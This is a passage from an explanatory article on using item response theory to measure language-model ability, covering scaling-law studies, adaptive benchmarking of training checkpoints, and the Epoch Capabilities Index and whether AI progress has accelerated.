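The studies so far rely on models that other people happened to release. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses DataDecide, a controlled experiment that trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 mixtures of training data. Copies saved at different stages of training brought the total to 6,612 models, all of which answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks.

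Truong and colleagues used the two-parameter IRT curve from earlier, where p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is ability and a is the question's slope. Their data were the probabilities that the language model gave to the correct answers, adjusted for answer length, rather than only whether each answer was right. A model that raises its probability for the correct answer from 10% to 30% has improved, even if it still picks the wrong one. They assumed that the adjusted probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with mean p. They fitted one version in which a differs between questions and a simpler one in which it is always 1.

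A second equation links ability to compute:

θ = m + k log C

Averaging p over a benchmark's questions then gives a predicted score for any amount of compute. The traditional method instead predicts the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct answers, and then converts loss into benchmark performance with an S-shaped curve. The loss formula includes a minimum that no amount of compute can get below, so predicted loss levels off as compute grows, while the ability formula has no such limit.

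Truong and colleagues compared methods of using small models to predict which data mixtures would give the best accuracy at 1 billion parameters. They estimated the questions' difficulties from five mixtures and tested the predictions on the other 20. They measured success by "decision accuracy", the share of the 190 pairs of those 20 mixtures that a method puts in the right order.

| Benchmarks | Result for the ability-based method |
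|---|---|
| ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU | About equal to traditional fits to answer probabilities, and better than fits to accuracy |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than both kinds of traditional fit |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No useful trend |

It did this with only 50 questions per benchmark for each new model. (Truong and colleagues call this a 99.9% reduction, but going from 37,682 questions to 500 is a 98.7% reduction.) They attribute the failures to questions too similar in difficulty to separate models of different ability.

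Decision accuracy measures only whether a method ranks data mixtures in the right order, so a method that overestimated every mixture by ten points would still get a perfect score. The comparison with accuracy-based fits therefore shows that the ability-based method is often better for choosing data, but not that it predicts the shape of the scaling curve more accurately.

Truong and colleagues report that ability rises linearly with log compute on all ten benchmarks. They show this for one representative mixture and say that the others are similar. A break in the trend is far easier to find with fourteen model sizes trained on the same data than with three or four. A large break would have been visible in their graphs, but they didn't test for a gentle one. Their largest models have only a billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether returns fall at the scale of the leading models.

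### Compute spent on answering

Truong and colleagues also applied their method to test-time compute, in the form of repeated attempts at the same question. This is a separate experiment, with 12 existing models, 120 questions from four benchmarks and up to 2,500 attempts per question. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a question in one attempt, then

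pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.1 per attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and over 99.99% in a hundred. This curve flattens because of the arithmetic of repeated attempts, while the model's ability stays the same, so the flattening is not evidence about returns to training.

With a budget of 50 attempts per question, the ability-based method predicted the full curves more accurately than the traditional calculation for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark. Truong and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they had so few models. They also removed questions that models almost never solved, since these can't distinguish between models. Such questions matter most when k is large, because they are the ones still unsolved after hundreds of attempts. Leaving them out may make the returns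 to further attempts seem to run out sooner than they do.

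## Training runs where accuracy levels off and estimated ability keeps rising

Separately built models differ in many ways besides compute. Checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive stages of training, differ mainly in how much text the model has processed. Hofmann and colleagues used checkpoints to compare ordinary accuracy with Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive test that gives harder questions to stronger models. They took 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs. Five of the models have about 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the sixth has 65 billion. Pairing the checkpoints with the six benchmarks from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard gave 2,802 combinations.

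In their clearest example, accuracy stops rising near the end of training while estimated ability keeps going up. Federiakin claimed the reverse, that averages hide a slowdown which ability estimates reveal. (Accuracy here is the score on a single benchmark, not an average over six.)

### How the adaptive test works

The researchers first fitted the two-parameter IRT curve to the leaderboard results of 102 other models, one benchmark at a time, to estimate each question's difficulty and slope. They left out fine-tuned and merged models and any relatives of the six models they planned to test. Each checkpoint then takes the test as follows:

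1. It answers a question of average difficulty.
2. The program estimates its ability from all its answers so far.
3. The program picks the unused question with the most Fisher information at that ability.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the checkpoint has answered a set number of questions.

Fisher information is the a²p(1 − p) from the first section, and it is highest for steep questions that the model has an even chance of getting right. Here are three invented questions:

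| Slope | Difficulty | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The program would give the second question to a model of ability 0 and the third to a model of ability 3. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five questions like the second would therefore give a standard error of about 0.2 for the weaker model and about 2 for the stronger one.

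Testers can also end a test once the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. Li and colleagues use a similar stopping rule for finished models.

### The end of OLMo2-7B's training

OLMo2-7B comes from Ai2, where most of the study's authors work. Over the last 30% of its training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuates around the same level, while the adaptive estimate, also based on 500 questions, keeps rising until the end. Over the whole run, the rank correlation between score and training progress is 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for the adaptive estimate. A correlation of 1 would mean every checkpoint scored higher than the one before.

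The apparent plateau in accuracy may come partly from using so few questions, and it could lead someone watching only accuracy to conclude that further training was pointless. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.8 points with 500 questions, compared with 0.4 points with all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag. If every checkpoint answered the same 500 questions, some of that error would cancel out when comparing checkpoints, but a small gain would still be easy to miss.

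Accuracy on the full benchmark can rise very steadily. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters and tested them on all of HellaSwag at 21 stages. The rank correlation between training stage and accuracy averaged 0.99 by Kendall's measure, which is usually stricter than the one Hofmann and colleagues used. However, the models had only reached 70% accuracy when training stopped, so they still had plenty of room to improve.

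### Better weights or better questions?

Fluid Benchmarking replaces accuracy with an IRT estimate and random questions with chosen ones. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hofmann and colleagues also calculated IRT estimates from random questions. The table gives the rank correlation with training progress, averaged over all six models and benchmarks.

| Questions per benchmark | Accuracy, random questions | IRT, random questions | IRT, adaptive questions |
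|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| All | 0.85 | – | – |

With 500 questions, switching from plain accuracy to IRT adds 0.06, and choosing the questions instead of sampling them at random adds another 0.03. With 10 questions, almost all of the improvement comes from choosing them. Plain accuracy scores 0.85 when every question is asked, the same as IRT on 500 random questions. Much of the apparent weakness of averages in this comparison therefore comes from using too few questions.

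It is tempting to credit the IRT gain to the way an ability scale stretches out scores near 100%. But stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the scores, and a rank correlation depends only on their order. If every checkpoint answers the same questions, the order of the ability estimates depends only on

Σau

where u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the question's slope. This is a weighted total, and the questions' difficulties don't appear in it. IRT must then get its advantage by giving less weight to questions that separate models poorly. (If checkpoints got different random questions, IRT would also correct for some sets being harder than others.)

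On HellaSwag, even the IRT weights made no difference. With 100 questions, the average correlation was 0.88 for accuracy, 0.88 for IRT on random questions and 0.98 for the adaptive test. The OLMo2-7B result therefore probably comes more from the choice of questions than from the latent scale. Late in training, a random set contains many questions that the model nearly always gets right, while the adaptive test concentrates on those it still sometimes gets wrong. A plain average over harder questions might have shown some of the same progress.

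The adaptive test also selects fewer faulty questions. On MMLU, the broad test of academic subjects, random sets of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 known labelling errors each, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets.

### A score can keep rising and still slow down

Hofmann and colleagues call the rank correlation a measure of saturation, but it doesn't depend on the size of the gains. Suppose one model's ability is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 over five checkpoints, and another's is 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875. Both have a rank correlation of 1, even though the second model's gains halve each time. OLMo2-7B's correlation of 0.99 is good evidence against a plateau in estimated ability, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown.

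Some slowdown in ability gains per training step would be normal. If ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, going from 1% to 10% of a training run multiplies compute by ten, while going from 70% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.43. The last 30% of the run would then add about 15% as much ability as the earlier stretch. That gain might barely show on a benchmark where the model already did well.

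Checkpoints aren't ideal for testing this prediction, though. Developers usually change the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model, during a run. A checkpoint halfway through a long run may therefore be worse than a finished model that used the same compute. For that reason, Truong and colleagues fitted their line relating ability to compute only to final checkpoints.

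A low correlation between scores and training progress can also result from a test's format, not only from the test having become too easy. The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained were still at chance level on MMLU after 210 billion tokens, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with training progress. The correlation rose to 0.95 when the researchers had the models judge the text of each answer instead of choosing a letter, so the models had been learning even though the usual format didn't show it.

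A rising ability estimate can also be wrong. Hofmann and colleagues first tried a single ability for all six benchmarks and found that it rose on TruthfulQA during the training of Amber-6.7B, even though the model was becoming less truthful. The fitted model hid the decline because it gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. Partly for this reason, they gave each benchmark its own scale. Other methods that combine many benchmarks into one could hide declines in the same way.

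### Does IRT make scores noisier?

Madaan and colleagues had earlier warned of a "false promise" of IRT for language models. They tested ten models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values, so differences between the models' scores were noise for anyone comparing training methods. They scored the models on whole benchmarks and with tinyBenchmarks, which uses IRT to estimate a full score from 100 fixed questions. The tinyBenchmarks scores were noisier than the full scores on all three benchmarks they tried.

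The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows roughly how large the noise would be with 100 random questions if luck on individual questions caused all of it.

| Benchmark | Total questions | Noise, all questions (points) | Noise, tinyBenchmarks (points) | Rough noise from 100 random questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.86 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
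| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 2.1 |

Having fewer questions could account for most of the increase, so these figures alone don't show that IRT is to blame.

Hofmann and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of questions. They added up a score's rises and falls between checkpoints and divided the total by its net change over the run. A steady climb gives a value close to 1, and a noisier one gives a higher value. With 100 questions per benchmark, tinyBenchmarks averaged 30.5, accuracy on random questions 19.8, and the adaptive test 6.1. The criticism was partly right, since an IRT method with a fixed set of questions was noisier than simple accuracy. In a passage headed "The False False Promise of Item Response Theory", Hofmann and colleagues reply that the problem comes from giving every model the same questions, and that adapting the questions to each model fixes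 it.

The reply is convincing for changes within a run. But they didn't repeat any run with different seeds, so they didn't show that the adaptive test would reduce the noise Madaan and colleagues had measured. Their averages are also easily distorted, because a score that ends close to where it started has a tiny net change, which makes its ratio enormous. That may be why accuracy came out noisier on full benchmarks (23.8) than on 500 random questions (10.2), which otherwise makes little sense.

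*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptive testing gives unstable estimates when a few questions get very large weights. A question's information grows with the square of its slope, so the program favours questions with steep estimated slopes, and some of those estimates will be too high by chance. The ability estimate may then look more precise than it is.

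### Questions that nobody has solved

If every model used to fit an IRT curve fails a question, their answers show that the question is hard but not how hard. A difficulty of 5 fits the answers well, and 50 fits even better. Only the statistical model's prior assumptions keep the estimate finite, and all such questions end up with nearly the same estimated difficulty. An adaptive test would soon give a much stronger new model these questions, but the estimates wouldn't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the curves regularly with results from newer models.

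Estimated slopes may not carry over to stronger models either. Madaan and colleagues set aside the best 14 of 70 models and found that the questions that best distinguished the weaker models from one another often failed to distinguish the top 14. Some questions that all the weaker models got wrong helped distinguish the top 14.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed 29 models' answers to the text-only multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. These questions measured ability most precisely around −0.35, close to where most of the models were. Precision fell sharply above 0, where only the strongest two or three were. The test therefore measured the best models poorly even though it was very hard. Average accuracy was only 17%, so this isn't a ceiling effect in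 the usual sense.

The drop may be exaggerated, however. Sharma and colleagues removed 85 of the 513 questions because none of the 29 models had solved them. Some of those questions might distinguish between stronger models, so the calculation probably understates how useful the exam will be for future models.

The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. With only 29 models, the location of the peak moved when the researchers repeated the fitting from different starting values. They also capped slopes at 5, which affected between 14% and 26% of the questions. At its most informative point, a question with a slope of 5 provides about 11 times as much information as one with the median slope of 1.49, so a minority of questions largely determine the peak. The fitted curve also does not account for guessing.

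Other hard benchmarks seem better able to measure stronger models. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, puts the strongest of its 47 model configurations at an ability of about 1.63, and many of its 820 questions have estimated difficulties above that. Those questions can separate stronger models if the difficulty estimates are reliable.

*FrontierMat* (2026) separates strong models without estimating latent ability. It tests research and development in materials science, and includes 129 problems that no general-purpose model in the study solved. Two Qwen models that score 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials benchmark are 18.7 points apart on FrontierMat. When the researchers resampled its problems 10,000 times, GPT-6-Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the samples. That is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a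 few lucky problems, though five models are too few to show whether progress is slowing.

Writing harder questions takes time, so some researchers have tried to learn more from the questions that models already solve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a language model to compare pairs of correct solutions, including their reasoning and tool use, and predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. The average squared error was 0.26, less than a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average older one. But language-model judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Someone relying on this method at the time could have mistaken a jump in ability for a slowdown.

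## The strongest models since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The late-2024 reports of a slowdown were about a handful of very expensive models, which hardly appear in the studies of open models and training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has followed the expensive models since 2023. According to its *interpreting eci*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark can cover the whole period. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models from 2023 and 2026 can both have an ECI score even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

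On the ECI, which is an estimate of ability, the best models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. Federiakin had expected such estimates to reveal a slowdown that averages hide.

### Placing models that took different tests on one scale

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which models each score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the two-parameter IRT curve, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. C is the model's capability, D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

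Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 73% on the old benchmark, so its capability is about 1. Model Y scores 95% on the old benchmark, so its capability is about 3. Y also scores 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals Y's capability, about 3. Model Z scores 73% on the new benchmark, so its capability is about 4. Z is therefore about three units ahead of X, although the two have no test in common.

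The estimates here depend on a single link, Y. If Y had scored 97% on the old benchmark, its estimated capability would be 3.5, and Z's would also rise by half a unit. The real index has many such links, so any one score matters much less.

The researchers estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores. These scores came from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models for the current index. In November 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian version, which keeps the same curve but produces a range of plausible values for each capability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which excludes models with only very high or very low scores.

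The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for any latent ability. The paper fixes them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one of its units equals about 24 index points.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As on other item response theory (IRT) scales, this equality comes from the choice of curve. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, has a slope of 0.08, so ten more points multiply the odds by 2.2. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual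 puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so ten more points multiply them by 8.2.

### What happens to a fixed average

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4. The published slopes imply that a plain average of the two would rise by 39 points as a model's ECI went from 138 to 150, by 22 points from 150 to 162, and by 7 points from 162 to 174. Each step is 12 ECI points, so the shrinking gains are again due to the ceiling effect.

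The obvious remedy is to swap in harder benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, does this to keep its Intelligence Index, an average of several evaluations, useful. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November 2026 with a score of 65, based on nine evaluations. If all nine counted equally, replacing one on which the leader scored 95% with one on which it scored 30% would lower its index score by about 7 points. A chart that joined the scores from before and after the change would show a decline even though the model had not become less capable.

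Artificial Analysis can avoid this by running older models on the new evaluations, as long as those models are still available. But the oldest ones would score close to zero on the hardest tests, so the average would measure early progress poorly.

The average works well enough for comparing current models and is easier to check. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 166 and 164 for the two models.

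### Scores and trends from GPT-4 to GPT-6

These scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The two models that fix the scale have no interval, and the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to those two.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | – |
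| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The reports that labs were struggling to beat GPT-4 had some basis. Claude 3 Opus scored almost the same as GPT-4, which was released almost a year earlier. But o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, was already ten points ahead of both.

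OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch fitted separate straight lines to the 13 reasoning models and the 10 non-reasoning models that set a new record for their type. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, which is a simplification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had earlier put the overall pace at 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units.

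Progress among the reasoning models shows no sign of slowing. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Given the uncertainty in Fable 5's score, the later rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, so a modest slowdown or a modest acceleration is possible.

Shorter stretches are easy to misread. No model released in July or August 2026 beat Fable 5, and by the end of August the trend line was 2.5 points above the best score. Artificial Analysis then published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 9 September, when Epoch's trend line was at 165.6. Lee gives the model an ECI of 166, but the two figures may come from slightly different fits, since GPT-5.6 Sol has 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2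 Astra led the index by mid-November. A model on the trend line would have scored about 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174.

The Rosetta Stone paper estimates a larger step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (1.0 units) than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (0.6 units), although many people found the later step less impressive. The researchers suggest that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also warn that their estimates for early models rest on few scores.

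### When the pace changed

In the same paper, the best fit has progress speeding up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This isn't strong evidence by itself, because the method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. The best-fitting break was again in April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Two joined lines fit better than a single line on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. In resampled data, the later pace was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one, and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

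That whole range lies before the first reasoning model, which is hard to explain if reasoning models caused the acceleration. The method may partly explain the early dates, because it requires the two lines to meet and reasoning models seem to have started with a jump. Epoch's line for reasoning models begins in September 2024, 4.7 points above the other line. Extended backwards, it would cross the other line in February 2024, so a method that can't represent a jump will tend to date the change too early.

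But progress among non-reasoning models also accelerated. Their best score rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, or about 2 points a year, and then by 8.8 points in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the earlier rate would be about 7 points a year, which is still slower than the later one. Reasoning models probably explain much of the acceleration, but not all of it.

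### The April 2026 test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for an acceleration more carefully, on four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon from the research organisation METR, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. Epoch AI built the other two as new indices with IRT, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from the second version of WeirdML.

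They fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Single line | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and others each have a constant pace |
| Line with an optional break | The pace may change once, on a date chosen to fit the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
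| Power law | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | Capability becomes infinite on a finite date |

A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted models not used to fit them. For the ECI, they started with data up to June 2024, fitted each curve and measured its errors on later models. Then they added the next model and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to rely mainly on errors in the six months after each cutoff.

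Because a single unusual model could decide which curve won, they also repeated the comparison leaving out one observation at a time. A curve stayed in the group of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. They also prepared the data in four ways. One used only the main numbered releases of three companies, and another interpolated between record scores so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

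Progress had accelerated on the ECI, the METR measure and the mathematics index. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit these three measures best overall. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well, so the test can't distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration.

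A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Epoch warns that the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, because a computer can check the answers. Skills that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly. The three results also overlap, since the mathematics index and the ECI share several benchmarks, including FrontierMath.

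The two separate lines and the line with a break could show a slowdown, but none of the eight curves slows down smoothly, so the comparison could miss gradually diminishing returns. The lack of such a curve hardly matters on the three measures where accelerating curves beat a straight line. On WeirdML, where the straight line won, a curve that gradually flattened might have done just as well.

### How reliable the scale is

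The ECI uses an S-shaped curve to relate benchmark scores to capability. The Rosetta Stone paper also tested a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%, and both versions explained about 87% of the variance in scores. But on the S-shaped curve, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark takes 3.7 times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 55%, while on the clipped line both gains take the same amount. The paper compares how well the two versions fit, but not the yearly trends they imply.

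This is less of a problem than it was for Federiakin's logits. The ECI's benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so a model near the top of one is usually in the middle of another, where the two curves nearly agree. The problem is greatest for the strongest models, because few benchmarks are still difficult for them. *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index, in which a score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4.

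New benchmarks have the opposite problem. Most models do badly on them at first, so few scores are informative, and the Rosetta Stone paper suggests that its method overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. A model that does well on one would then be rated too capable until more results came in, which could make the latest progress look faster than it is.

The uncertainty intervals for the top models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all run from about 159 to about 165. The width of Fable 5's interval equals five months of progress at the recent pace. This overlap doesn't prove that the models are tied, because much of the error is shared. If the estimated difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is wrong, all four scores move together. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives direct comparison between models as one reason for the Bayesian version of the index.

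This uncertainty affects the change of pace less than it affects the ranking. Even measured from the top of o1's interval to the bottom of Fable 5's, the rise is more than 10 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch calculates such scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and estimating capability again from the benchmarks in one field. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every field. Astra's 170 therefore means it is as far ahead of GPT-5 in mathematics as GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

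An outside reconstruction, *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* (2026), scores models on four abilities and places groups of people on the same scales. It estimates that models have probably passed the average person, but not human experts, in fluid intelligence. The extra detail makes the results less stable, however. Four of the ten fitting runs reached a different solution, which moved the forecast dates for overtaking people by a few months to years.

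The index also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks, such as double counting when a benchmark is split in two. The current list has four entries for FrontierMath, the old and new versions of two difficulty ranges, so a model with results on all four gets credit several times for much the same skill. The yearly trend doesn't seem to depend on any particular benchmark, though. When the Rosetta Stone paper dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. The paper also compared benchmarks whose results the labs publish with those whose results they don't. Models came out only 0.12 units higher on the published ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

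*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the acceleration on the ECI and on METR's measure may be a measurement artefact common to both, because people design benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If benchmark writers and labs both turned towards mathematics and programming in 2024, for example, capability would seem to speed up on any measure built from those tests. The WeirdML result fits this explanation, though it also fits Epoch's. Dropping benchmarks at random can't rule out this explanation, because the remaining ones would have the same bias.

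Scores on the index can also overstate how useful a model is. Hong tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Faster progress with diminishing returns

Even if the acceleration is entirely real, it doesn't contradict diminishing returns to compute. The ECI trends plot capability against date, and spending on compute rose sharply between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

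Suppose a company spends 1 unit on compute in the first year, 4 in the second and 16 in the third. Its best model gains 6 points from the first year to the second and 14 from the second to the third. Progress per year has more than doubled, but the gain per extra unit spent has fallen from 2 points (6 points for 3 units) to about 1.2 (14 points for 12 units). Some of the gain presumably came from better methods, so the return to compute alone would be even lower.

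The Rosetta Stone paper tries to separate compute from methods with

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. From three families of Llama models, the researchers estimated k at 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units of capability, or about 9 index points. They estimated that better methods add another 0.30 units a year. To reach the overall pace of 0.55, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold each year.

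The next table applies these estimates to different rates of growth.

| Growth in compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Total gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4-fold | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 10-fold | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 4-fold | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Returns to compute diminish equally steeply in every row, because each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units. Yet the pace of progress more than doubles between the first row and the last two. Faster growth in compute and faster improvement in methods can each produce the same pace, so a chart of capability against time can't show which one is responsible. That pace happens to be close to the 0.69 units a year that the paper found after April 2024.

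The estimates behind the table are rough. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.41 units in the LLaMA family, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and only 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1. If the last figure were right, it could be an early sign of a real break in the trend. The researchers are suspicious of it but couldn't find what caused the drop. With only four models in each family, it could easily be a quirk of the data.

The equation also leaves out the compute that models use when answering, which grew sharply with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch's April 2026 report notes that labs began using more of it at about the same time as they expanded reinforcement learning, so the effects are hard to separate. According to O'Shei, Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis index, and produced almost four times as much text as the median model. GPT-6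 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on that index at about 40% of the cost per task. The Rosetta Stone researchers used each model's best result when it had several from different settings, so part of the rise in capability may come from letting models work longer on each answer.

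## Giving ability a fixed unit in school tests and in task length

The equal spacing of Epoch's index depends on the curve that Epoch chose to fit. Psychometricians have argued about this problem for decades, mostly about school tests. They can usually agree on which of two pupils knows more, but not on which has gained more.

### The same answers on three scales

With a slope of 1 for every question, the IRT curve is

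p = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Now replace the ability θ with its exponential, A = exp(θ), and the difficulty b with B = exp(b). The same model becomes

p = A/(A + B)

A model with θ = 3 has a 73% chance of answering a question with b = 2 correctly. On the new scale, A is 20.1 and B is 7.4, and the chance is still 73%. The two versions give the same chance of a correct answer on every question, so no test results could fit one better than the other. The same is true of any other increasing function of θ, including the logarithm when θ is positive, as long as the response curve changes to match.

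The order of the models never changes, but the gaps between them do:

| Model | θ | Gain | exp(θ) | Gain | ln θ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | | 2.7 | | 0 | |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 54.6 | 34.5 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

If a developer released these models a year apart, progress would be steady on the first scale, accelerating on the second and slowing on the third.

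The psychometrician Frederic Lord rescaled ability in this way in 1975 and saw "no firm basis" for preferring the original scale. In *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, Ballou (2009) writes that many psychometricians have since concluded that IRT only ranks abilities, but he thinks they are wrong.

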